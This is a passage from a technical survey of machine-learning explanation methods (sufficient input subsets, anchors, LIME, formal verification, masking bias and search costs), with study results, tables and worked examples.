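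They then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and re-arrest tables, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at a second. Before and after each round of explanations, the students predicted what the classifier would do with ten new inputs. They could answer "I don't know" and were told to predict only if they were very confident. They did a similar exercise with questions about two pictures, predicting 20 answers before and after a single round of explanations.

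In the results, precision is the share of a student's predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of inputs for which the student made a prediction.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Income | One LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Income | One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Income | Two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
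| Income | Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | One LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | One anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | Two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest | Two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |
| Picture 1 | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| Picture 1 | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| Picture 1 | Anchors | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
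| Picture 2 | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Picture 2 | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Picture 2 | Anchors | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

Students were faster with anchors than with LIME in every comparison, and usually more precise. They were slightly more precise with LIME for re-arrest after one explanation and for income after two. Their coverage was lower with anchors than with either LIME or no explanation in every comparison.

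Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all inputs that students predicted correctly. For income predictions after one explanation, this share was 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors. But LIME users also got about 28% of the inputs wrong, while anchor users got none wrong. Anchors helped in this study mostly because people knew when not to guess. This matters if a wrong guess does serious harm, and much less if the aim is to predict as many decisions as possible. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

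### Do anchors help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected to two features of the 2018 design. When the classifier was usually right, students could do well by guessing the correct answer, without understanding the classifier. Students could also decline to answer, so the scoring favoured narrow explanations. In Hase and Bansal's own study, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong and participants had to answer every time.

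Thirty-two undergraduates took tests on film reviews and on the income table. In one test, they studied examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input with its prediction and had to say what the classifier would predict for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

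Anchors raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points on reviews and 5.01 on incomes, with 95% margins of 9.43 and 8.58 points. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero, but the margins are too wide to rule out a useful effect. The only clear improvement on either kind of data came from LIME, which raised accuracy on incomes by 11.25 points. The study did not let people abstain, although anchors had done best when they could, and it did not choose the explained examples for broad coverage. So it does not overturn the 2018 finding that people are usually right when an anchor applies, but it gives little reason to think that a few anchors teach people how a classifier behaves in general.

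In one case where the anchor failed to help, the classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the result for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The rule didn't apply to the new sentence because it lacks the word "bittersweet". That word was sufficient for the positive prediction, but participants needed to know what was necessary for it. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether it helped them, which weakens the 2018 preference poll as evidence.

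A better explanation does not necessarily make people trust a classifier more. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran studies with 818 non-experts, using biased classifiers and five explanation tools, including anchors. The better people understood a classifier, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

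If a prediction is close to the decision boundary, almost any change can reverse it, so the anchor has to constrain nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom the classifier predicted to earn more than $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor sets conditions on nine of the 12 features in the table: country, capital losses, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. The rule is precise but hardly applies to anyone else, and it mainly shows that the decision was close. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

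Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, given the precision requirement. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva repeated the set-up with the same three tables and four kinds of classifier, generated anchors for every validation input, and used a logic solver to look for conflicts. They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of table and classifier, affecting between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of anchors with opposite predictions. The longest rules had 17 conditions.

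A conflict here means that some possible input satisfies both rules, whether or not anyone has observed one. High precision limits how common such inputs can be. If two rules with opposite predictions each have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same D, every input in their overlap is an exception to one of them, so the overlap can be no larger than 5% of the sum of their coverages. Conflicts may be rare in practice, but when one occurs, the two explanations cannot both be right about that input.

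### Checking the rules by logic

Ribeiro and colleagues informally describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally and proposes using a decision procedure to check whether anchors are sufficient in the stricter sense that the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take.

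Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this check on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each anchor, a solver searched the whole input space for a counterexample. It found one for 80.5% of the anchors on the income table, 99.4% on the re-arrest table, 84.4% on a reoffending table and 99.7% on a credit table, but only 3.0% on Lending Club loans.

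The anchors behind these figures may still have met their own target, since a rule with a precision of 0.95 is allowed exceptions and the solver has to find only one. That exception may also be a combination of values that never occurs. But some exceptions are ordinary cases. In a table of animals, the anchor for classifying a pit viper as a reptile was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad in the same table meets all four conditions but is classified as an amphibian. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes anchors more carefully, as statements that the prediction persists with a certain probability if the listed features are present.

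Removing every exception makes the rules longer. When Ignatiev and colleagues repaired or trimmed the anchors until they had no exceptions and no unnecessary conditions, the average length rose from 2.8 conditions to 4.2 on the income table, and from 2.2 to 9.0 on the credit table.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a finite random sample of inputs. They prove that an anchor that allows any exceptions (precision below 1) is never informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can produce any predictions on the sample by giving each point its own tiny region, and its output elsewhere can be set so that the rule keeps its stated precision. Anchors become informative if the tree's depth is limited or if their precision is exactly 1.

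The theorem concerns only what is possible. A random input that satisfies a rule with a precision of 0.95 still has a 95% chance of getting the stated prediction. But if the classifier can be arbitrarily complex, the exceptions could be anywhere within the rule, and a loan applicant who meets all its conditions can't tell from the anchor whether they are an exception.

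## What happens to the rest of the input?

The SIS search tests whether a subset of features is sufficient by replacing all the other features with a fixed stand-in. The anchors method draws the other features' values at random, and formal methods let those features take any value. "Sufficient" therefore has three different meanings, and a subset can pass one test and fail another for the same decision.

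### Three tests of sufficiency

Let S be the set of features kept, and let z supply the values of the rest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* defines the tests as follows:

1. With a fixed mask, the classifier must predict the original class for one chosen z.
2. With random values, it must do so with a probability of at least 1 − δ when z comes from a given distribution.
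3. With any value allowed, it must do so for every z, either across the whole input space or within a small distance ε of the original input.

An SIS passes a version of the first test in which the score must also reach τ. To see how the tests differ, take a classifier with three yes/no features:

f = x₁ OR (x₂ XOR x₃)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At the input x = (0, 1, 0), the output is 1. In the table, the fixed mask is all zeros, and each random value is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

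| Features kept | Output with the zero mask | Chance of output 1 with random values | Output 1 for every value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/4 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | No |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1/2 | No |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

With the zero mask, {2} is sufficient because features 1 and 3 were already 0, so masking them leaves the input unchanged. With the mask (0, 1, 1), the fully masked input still produces 0, but feature 3 alone is sufficient and feature 2 alone is not.

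If the other inputs take random values, keeping {2} preserves the output with probability 3/4, so {2} is sufficient at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.95. Keeping nothing also gives 3/4, because f is 1 for six of the eight possible inputs. The minimal sufficient subset at 0.7 is therefore the empty set, not {2}. At 0.95 the smallest sufficient subset is {2, 3}.

If the remaining features can take any value, {2} is not sufficient, because (0, 1, 1) produces 0. Features 2 and 3 together keep the output at 1 whatever the value of feature 1.

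### What each test guarantees

Testing with a fixed mask takes one call to the classifier and shows how it treats one other input. Testing with random values takes many calls and shows how often the prediction holds, but only for the distribution the values were drawn from. The third test rules out any exceptions, but it requires a proof, which can be infeasible for a large network. A subset that passes the third test across the whole input space also passes the other two, for any mask and any distribution. Passing the first two tests does not guarantee passing the third.

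If a subset must preserve the output for every value of the remaining features, keeping an extra feature only removes possibilities, so sufficiency is monotone and a greedy search ends with a subset-minimal subset. Neither is guaranteed once the test allows exceptions. In the table, {2} preserves the output three times in four, but {1, 2} does so only half the time.

Sampling can't prove that a subset is sufficient. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature. Every feature except the first may contribute positively at all the sampled points, which suggests that fixing the first guarantees a positive decision. But the second feature's contribution can drop sharply between those points, far enough to reverse the decision.

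The distance ε matters a great deal in the third test. If a yes/no feature may move by less than 1, it cannot move at all, and even the empty subset passes. Something similar happens with images when each pixel may change only slightly, because the masked part of the picture remains visible. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* reports how often subsets for handwritten digits preserved the prediction under each test:

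| Method | Share of pixels kept | Pixels vary by up to 0.12 | Random pixels | Zero mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| Gradient-based search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

The test meant to be strictest was the easiest to pass because it let the pixels change so little. Its figures may also be too high, since the researchers used an adversarial attack to find harmful pixel values, and an attack can miss some. The zero mask was the hardest test for every method. As with the sentence pairs, the low figure for SIS suggests that the search used a different mask. The gradient-based search passed the zero mask far less often than SIS, even though it kept 17 times as many pixels.

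The size of a sufficient subset can depend on the definition of sufficiency. The same researchers trained a separate network for each test to output a sufficient subset along with each prediction. For film reviews, the average subset was 29% of the text when a mask token replaced the other words and 50% when random words did. For digits, the order was reversed, with an average of 23.7% of the pixels when zeros replaced the others and 0.65% when random values did. These differences reflect the training as well as the definitions, but they show that neither test always requires a larger subset.

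### Choosing a mask

Carter and colleagues prefer to mask a feature with its average value. For a linear model, this changes the prediction by the same amount as a random replacement from the data does on average. To check whether this is roughly true of their beer-review network, they picked a random word from a random review 10,000 times and replaced it with either the average word or a random one. The mean change in the predicted aroma was about −0.0007 in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.013 for the average word and 0.018 for random words.

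Three alternatives changed the predictions more than the average did: a vector of zeros, the padding symbol that fills out short reviews, and deleting the word. Carter and colleagues took this to mean that these masks give the network more information than the average does. Their results support using the average rather than zeros to mask a single word. But an SIS for aroma typically leaves about 96% of the review masked, and a replacement that has little effect on the prediction when used once may have a larger effect when used 160 times. The average of the vocabulary's vectors also doesn't represent any actual word.

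The mask also limits which features an explanation can contain. If a feature already equals its masked value, masking it changes nothing, so it can never belong to a minimal subset. With a zero mask, therefore, no SIS can include the black background of a handwritten digit. This excludes the gap at the top of a 4, even though the gap helps to distinguish the digit from a 9 and a network may well use it.

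Carter and colleagues give a more general version of this for a classifier that compares the input with a fixed pattern c. If τ is the score of the full input, the SIS contains the features of the pattern for which

|xᵢ − cᵢ| < |zᵢ − cᵢ|

where zᵢ is the stand-in. A feature enters only if its real value is closer to the pattern than the stand-in is. Moving the stand-in closer to the pattern can remove a feature from the explanation even though the classifier and the input stay the same.

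Blurring part of an image looks more natural than painting it one colour, but it leaves much of the information in place. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a network may rely heavily on a region even if it is insensitive to blur there. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but it may put back what the mask was meant to remove. If the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. The remaining pixels may then wrongly appear sufficient because the generative model has restored the evidence.

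### Why masked images are unfamiliar

A classifier learns from complete photographs. An SIS for a small photograph typically keeps fewer than 5% of the pixels and replaces the rest with a single colour or an average image. The resulting picture is unlike anything in the training data. Training does not directly determine how the network should respond to such a picture, and its response can depend on the mask as well as on the pixels kept. Systematic errors of this kind are called *missingness bias*.

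Balasubramanian and Feizi measured the effect on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained to recognise the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. They masked more and more of each image and recorded the accuracy, using black, grey (the average colour of ImageNet) or their own method, *layer masking*. This method carries the mask through the network and, at each layer, fills a narrow border around the visible region with the average of neighbouring values. This avoids a sharp artificial edge and keeps the masked content out of the calculation.

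The figures below are average accuracies over the range from nothing masked to everything masked. The "most important first" order comes from existing maps of the important parts of each image.

| What they masked | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches, random order | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Square patches, most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Irregular regions, random order | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
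| Irregular regions, most important first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

With black or grey squares, masking at random did more damage than masking the most important parts first. If masking only removed information, the opposite should happen. But scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, both ImageNet classes that the network tended to predict for such images. The important squares usually lie next to each other, so masking them first produces less of a grid. With layer masking, masking the most important parts first does more damage, as expected, which is good evidence that the mask caused the anomaly.

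Grey did better than black in every row, which fits Carter and colleagues' preference for averages. But accuracy with grey on random squares was 0.240, less than half that of layer masking, so the average colour is far from neutral for this network.

The mask's colour can also push the prediction towards a particular wrong class. With black masks, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and it classified a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. The mask's shape can instead help the network predict the right class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi masked a pair of sunglasses exactly along its outline, a dark silhouette of sunglasses remained.

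To separate shape from colour, they cut each outline mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners. This kept the colour and the masked area the same but destroyed the outline. Moving the quarters also exposed parts of the object, so they compared the change in accuracy across masking methods. On average, layer masking depended least on the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey masks preserved much more of the accuracy than layer masking, which suggests that the network was recognising the silhouettes.

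The masking method also affects explanations. For each method, Balasubramanian and Feizi computed LIME scores on 512 images, then greyed out the 20 patches with the highest scores. Accuracy fell to 70% for patches chosen with black masks, 61% with grey and 33% with layer masking. LIME was the same each time, but the patches it ranked highest with layer masking mattered more to the network.

How unfamiliar a masked image is also depends on the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier results in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy with 80% of the image blacked out. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches, so they can also drop the masked patches instead of replacing them with a colour.

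### Can the bias be corrected?

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study medical classifiers, including one for brain scans. In one of their examples, masking irrelevant parts of a scan changes the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without random masking:

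bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on full inputs)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. Suppose a classifier labels half of the full scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. This measure can miss serious errors, because a classifier that labels the wrong half of the masked scans "tumor" would still score zero.

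Earlier remedies retrain the network on masked inputs or change its design. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and add a linear correction to its output:

R(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the vector of class scores before they are converted to probabilities. The correction fits W and b to pairs of full and masked inputs, with the class predicted for the full input as the target. For two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesign did. Built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned.

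That conclusion is only partly reassuring for sufficient subsets. The correction is trained to give a masked scan the same label as the full one, even when the mask covers the tumour. It can therefore learn to restore the usual class frequencies without recovering any evidence from the image. The tests also masked at most 15/16 (about 94%) of an image, slightly less than the share masked to leave a typical SIS in a small photograph.

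Training a network on masked inputs makes them familiar to it, but Balasubramanian and Feizi object that this produces a different model. An explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original. Retraining can also reduce accuracy. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trained networks to output their own subsets. When these networks were trained against small changes to the other pixels, their accuracy fell by 1.96 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, although it rose by 0.15 on digits. A network trained on images with grey patches may also still use the outline of the mask.

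There is a good case for simple masks. Carter and colleagues chose the average because it works with any existing classifier, takes little computation and gives the same answer every time. Random replacements take much more computation and can give different explanations of the same decision. They also argue that an average input should not lead to a noteworthy decision, which makes it a sensible starting point for explaining unusual decisions. For some classifiers, a particular mask has a natural meaning. BERT, a language model, learns during its initial training to fill in words hidden by a special mask token, so it has seen that token before, though not in texts where the token replaces most of the words.

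### When features depend on one another

Fixed masks and independent random draws both ignore how one feature can constrain another. For example, a table might have columns for "has an elderly member", "has a disabled member" and "has an elderly or disabled member". If a test keeps a "yes" in the first column and sets the third to "no", the resulting row describes a household that cannot exist.

Those columns come from a case study by Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They trained a network on records from SNAP, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States, to flag households whose benefits might be wrong. The network used 20 yes/no features, ten of which follow from the other ten under the programme's rules. Strobel and colleagues encoded these rules in a causal model, so changing one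 feature also updates the features that depend on it.

They then listed the causes of each flag. A cause here is a minimal set of features whose change would remove the flag, if necessary with some other features held at their actual values, so it is closer to a contrastive reason than to a sufficient subset. When they treated all 20 features as independent, the median number of causes per household profile rose from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, meaning that changing them no longer removed the flag once the dependent features had updated. Only 166 exactly matched a cause found with the causal model.

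Strobel and colleagues warn that the 14.9% is specific to their causal model and network, and it is not an error rate for SIS or anchors. The study covered only 11 household profiles, and the causal model left out some of the programme's rules. The network was also weak, with 62.8% accuracy compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common class. In their larger tests on artificial data, only 5.0% of the causes found by treating features as independent were spurious, but another 74.3% were larger than necessary because changing one feature would have changed others through the causal model.

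Dependence between features can also make sufficient subsets smaller. In the XOR example, {2} was not sufficient when the other features could take any value, but only because of the input (0, 1, 1). If features 2 and 3 are never both 1 in real inputs, that input cannot occur, and feature 2 alone guarantees the output.

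## How can the search handle large inputs?

A full pass of backward selection over p features takes p(p + 1)/2 calls to the classifier, or about p²/2. A 32 by 32 pixel photograph needs 524,800 calls. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a common input size for image classifiers, needs about 1.26 billion, which would take 35 hours at 10,000 calls per second. Doubling an image's width and height multiplies the number of calls by about 16.

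### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding a smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard type that turns negative values into zero. This holds when the other features take fixed stand-in values, as they do for an SIS. Checking a proposed subset takes only one call to the classifier, but a method that always found a smallest one quickly would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. If the other features take random values, or any value within a set distance, the problem is probably harder still, because even checking one subset can be infeasible.

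Finding an approximately smallest subset is also hard in the worst case. For a fixed mask, guaranteeing a subset within a factor of p^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any ε above zero. The whole input is already within a factor of p, so a fast method can guarantee very little improvement over returning everything. A heuristic can still work well on the networks and photographs that people use in practice.

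Finding a smallest sufficient subset can be hard even for simple models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use the strict test, in which the other features may take any value. They report that the problem is fast to solve for one linear model, NP-complete for one decision tree, and intractable for a vote between just two linear models. It is easy for a single linear model because the search can calculate separately how far each feature could push the score against the decision, then keep the features that could push it furthest.

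The same shortcut works for some models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), it works whenever each feature has only a few possible values. If the values are continuous and a neural network computes each contribution, even finding the worst value of a single feature is hard.

### Masking pixels in blocks

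For large photographs, Carter and colleagues use an approximation called Batched Gradient SIS. It gives each pixel i a mask value Mᵢ, which is 0 if the pixel is visible and 1 if it is masked, and computes

gᵢ = ∂f(x ⊙ (1 − M)) / ∂Mᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gradient gᵢ estimates how the score would change if pixel i were masked, assuming that the score keeps changing at its current rate. One gradient evaluation gives this estimate for every pixel, whereas BackSelect needs a separate call for each. The search then runs as follows:

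1. Start with every pixel visible and compute the gradient.
2. Mask the k pixels with the highest values of gᵢ, which are the ones the score should miss least, and put them on a stack as one block.
3. Recompute the gradient and repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Starting from the fully masked image, restore the blocks in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

Each subset takes about p/k gradient evaluations. With k = 100, a 299-by-299-pixel photograph needs about 900 evaluations, compared with four billion calls for the exact search. Carter and colleagues used ten graphics processors to find one subset for each of 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

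The subsets are always sufficient, because step 4 checks the score. They may be larger than those from the exact search and may include features that aren't needed. In the earlier worked example, the score was max(0.9·x₁·x₂, 0.8·x₃) and τ was 0.7. With k set to 2, the first subset is still {1, 2}, but the second is {3, 4}. It includes feature 4, which the classifier ignores, because features 3 and 4 are in the same block.

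The gradient can also be a poor estimate. On the full input in that example, it predicts that masking feature 1 would lower the score by 0.9. The score actually falls by 0.1, because feature 3 takes over.

Carter and colleagues ran the gradient-based method on small photographs with k set to 1 to see the effect of the gradient alone. Unlike the exact search, it kept mostly pixels near the edges of the image, although every subset from both methods reached the threshold of 0.99. It also needs the network's gradients, while the exact search needs only the scores.

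An exact search over only the pixels in the returned subset could remove some of the unnecessary ones. For a subset of 1,000 pixels, this would take 500,500 calls to the classifier.

### Regions instead of pixels

The search can also treat a patch of pixels as one feature. With 16 patches, a full backward pass takes only 136 calls, and trying all 65,536 subsets becomes feasible.

Choosing the patches is difficult. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a program that starts with large patches and divides them. It splits the image into four parts, masks every combination of them, and records which combinations preserve the classification. It then splits the parts in the successful combinations and tests again. After repeating this from several random starting partitions, it ranks the pixels by their responsibility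 for the classification, which tends to be highest for pixels that often appear in successful combinations. It then searches greedily down the ranking to produce the final subset.

The number of calls grows at most in proportion to 2^s·n·N, where s is the number of parts per split, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies this bound by 4, whereas quadratic growth in n would multiply it by 16. The tradeoff is that the final search relies on a ranking fixed in advance, while BackSelect reassesses every remaining pixel after each removal.

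Fixed patches can make explanations much larger. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues found that on ImageNet, anchors, which keep or replace whole patches, took an average of 119 seconds and kept 20.3% of the image, while SIS took 262 seconds and kept 0.15%. The two methods also test sufficiency differently, so patches account for only part of the gap in size.

Patches also affect how sensible an explanation looks, because a patch of a photograph often shows a recognisable piece of an object, while the same number of scattered pixels may show nothing recognisable. If a classifier can decide from scattered pixels, a search limited to patches will not reveal that it can.

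### Letting a cheap model guide the search

Even when the input is grouped into regions, there can be too many combinations to test. In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) study classifiers that recognise objects from point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space. They group each object's points into 16 or 40 regions, depending on the dataset. With 40 regions, there are 760,098 possible subsets of up to five regions, and testing each one requires many calls to the classifier because the test replaces the other regions with random patches from training objects.

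MiSS uses a surrogate, a simple linear model that predicts how well a set of regions will preserve the classification. The search has five steps:

1. Test each region alone and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Have a logic solver propose a set of regions. Every region has a cost, which is lower if the surrogate rates the region highly, and the solver looks for the cheapest set that it has not yet ruled out.
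3. Test the proposed set on the real classifier, drawing samples until the result is clear or the sampling limit is reached.
4. If the set fails, rule out that set and all its subsets. If it passes, look only for smaller sets.
5. Refit the surrogate to all the results so far and return to step 2.

The surrogate only decides what to test next, so a bad surrogate wastes time but can't make an insufficient set pass.

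Xing and Lagniez compared MiSS with anchors on the object collections ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, using the classifiers PointMLP and PointNet. The table gives the precision and the time per explanation.

| Objects and classifier | Anchors | MiSS, first sufficient set | MiSS, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 58.6% in 52.9 s | 86.9% in 22.7 s | 87.0% in 39.0 s |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 83.3% in 5.9 s | 91.4% in 10.1 s | 90.2% in 20.0 s |
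| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 93.8% in 20.2 s | 95.3% in 4.1 s | 95.0% in 36.1 s |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 95.8% in 8.3 s | 97.4% in 3.6 s | 97.2% in 20.9 s |

MiSS was more precise than anchors in all four cases but had lower coverage. The first sufficient set it found was about as precise as the final one. The search spent the remaining time looking for smaller sets and ruling them out.

If the search finishes, MiSS guarantees that no smaller set is sufficient, provided that adding a region never breaks sufficiency. Step 4 relies on this assumption when it discards the subsets of a failed set without testing them. The assumption can fail for a test that uses random values. In the earlier XOR example, features 1 and 2 together preserved the output less often than feature 2 alone, so a search that tested the pair first would wrongly rule out the single feature. MiSS avoids this mistake by testing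 single regions first, but it could still miss a sufficient pair inside a failed set of three. Xing and Lagniez acknowledge that without the assumption, their check on single removals shows only that no single region can be dropped.

### Proofs on a simplified network

For small networks, a program called a verifier can supply the proof that the strictest test requires. The usual search goes through the features once, releasing each in turn and using the verifier to check whether the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. If they don't, the search puts the feature back. This takes only p queries for p features, but each query is an NP-complete problem.

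*Explaining, Fast and Slow* describes how to reduce the computation each query needs by merging neurons that behave alike. The resulting smaller network outputs ranges instead of single numbers, and these ranges contain everything the original network could output. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the subset is also sufficient for the original network.

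If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. The verifier then produces a counterexample, and the search runs it through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the overlap came from the merging, and the search splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

A toy network in the same work has three features, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons in its middle layer. When only feature 3 is fixed, merging all three neurons gives a range of 17 to 59 for the predicted class and 4 to 28 for the other. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether feature 3 is enough. After one neuron is split off, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22. They no longer overlap, which proves that feature 3 is enough.

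The method returns the same subset as the usual search, in 41% less time for handwritten digits, 36% less for CIFAR-10 and 56% less for traffic signs. It is still slow, taking an average of 10,235 seconds, or nearly three hours, per traffic sign, compared with six and a half hours without merging.

The search can safely stop early, because the subset stays sufficient as it shrinks. After 100 seconds of searching on a handwritten digit, the subset averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without. The proofs of sufficiency cover only small changes to the other pixels, and verifiers cannot yet handle the largest networks.

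### Training a network to choose the features

A search has to start again for every input. A network can instead be trained to choose the features, so most of the computation happens before the first explanation.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train a network with two outputs, a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, each input goes through the network twice, first in full and then with the features outside the subset replaced. Training minimises

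L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a different prediction on the second pass, and L_card penalises large subsets. The weights λ and ξ set the balance. A larger ξ gives smaller subsets that are less often sufficient.

On ImageNet, this network produced a subset in about 0.0001 seconds, compared with 262 seconds for SIS. Its subsets were larger (0.46% of the image compared with 0.15%) and preserved the prediction slightly more often under small changes to the other pixels (80.9% of the time compared with 77.3%). But the explanations apply to the newly trained network, which was less accurate than the standard one.

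Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to produce the masks. In one pass, it outputs a separate mask for every class. Its training has four aims:

- the classifier should recognise the labelled objects from the visible part of the image
- it should be as uncertain as possible about the part that the mask hides
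- the mask should be small
- the mask should have a smooth outline

The second aim is for the mask to cover all the evidence for a class rather than just a sufficient part of it, so the result is closer to a collection of subsets than to one SIS.

The training uses the correct labels, not the classifier's own predictions. Stalder and colleagues chose this partly to get masks for objects the classifier misses, so a mask may show where the dog is in a photograph even if the classifier didn't recognise it. The method also doesn't check whether each mask is sufficient, although one more call to the classifier would check this. A trained selector can also reveal the class through its choice of features, which is a form of mask leakage.

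### Long texts and prompts

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token (a word or part of a word), so explaining a single page can require hundreds of searches. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation each search needs with greedy rationalisation, a form of forward selection that adds tokens one at a time until the model's original prediction is the most likely next token. In "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the constitutionality", the words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough for the model to predict "constitutionality".

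Building up takes little compute when the final subset is small. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 are enough, the search takes about 10,000 calls, compared with 500,500 for a full backward pass, and no call involves more than 10 tokens. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the compute per call grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. The total compute for finding a subset of m tokens in a text of t tokens is therefore proportional to m³t. For m = 10 and t = 1,000, this is on the order of the compute for a single call on the full text.

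A model can predict poorly when it receives so few tokens. When GPT-2, a language model from 2019, received only the word "the" at a later position in a text, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further on texts with words missing at random. This did not reduce its performance on complete texts, but the explanations apply to the adjusted model rather than the original.

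They tested the method on passages that name a country and later ask for its capital, with an irrelevant sentence in between. On 40 examples, they also found the smallest sufficient subset by exhaustive search. Greedy subsets were on average 1.2 times as long as the smallest, compared with 2.6 times for the best alternative, which ranked tokens by the model's attention weights. So a simple search came close to the smallest subsets despite the worst-case hardness results. However, 57% of the greedy subsets contained at least one token from the irrelevant sentence.

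A more limited search tries only endings of the text. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the minimal context length as the smallest number of final tokens from which a model predicts the next token correctly and with enough confidence. A text of t tokens has only t endings to try, but the result includes all tokens from the earliest one needed to the end, even if the prediction doesn't depend on all of them.

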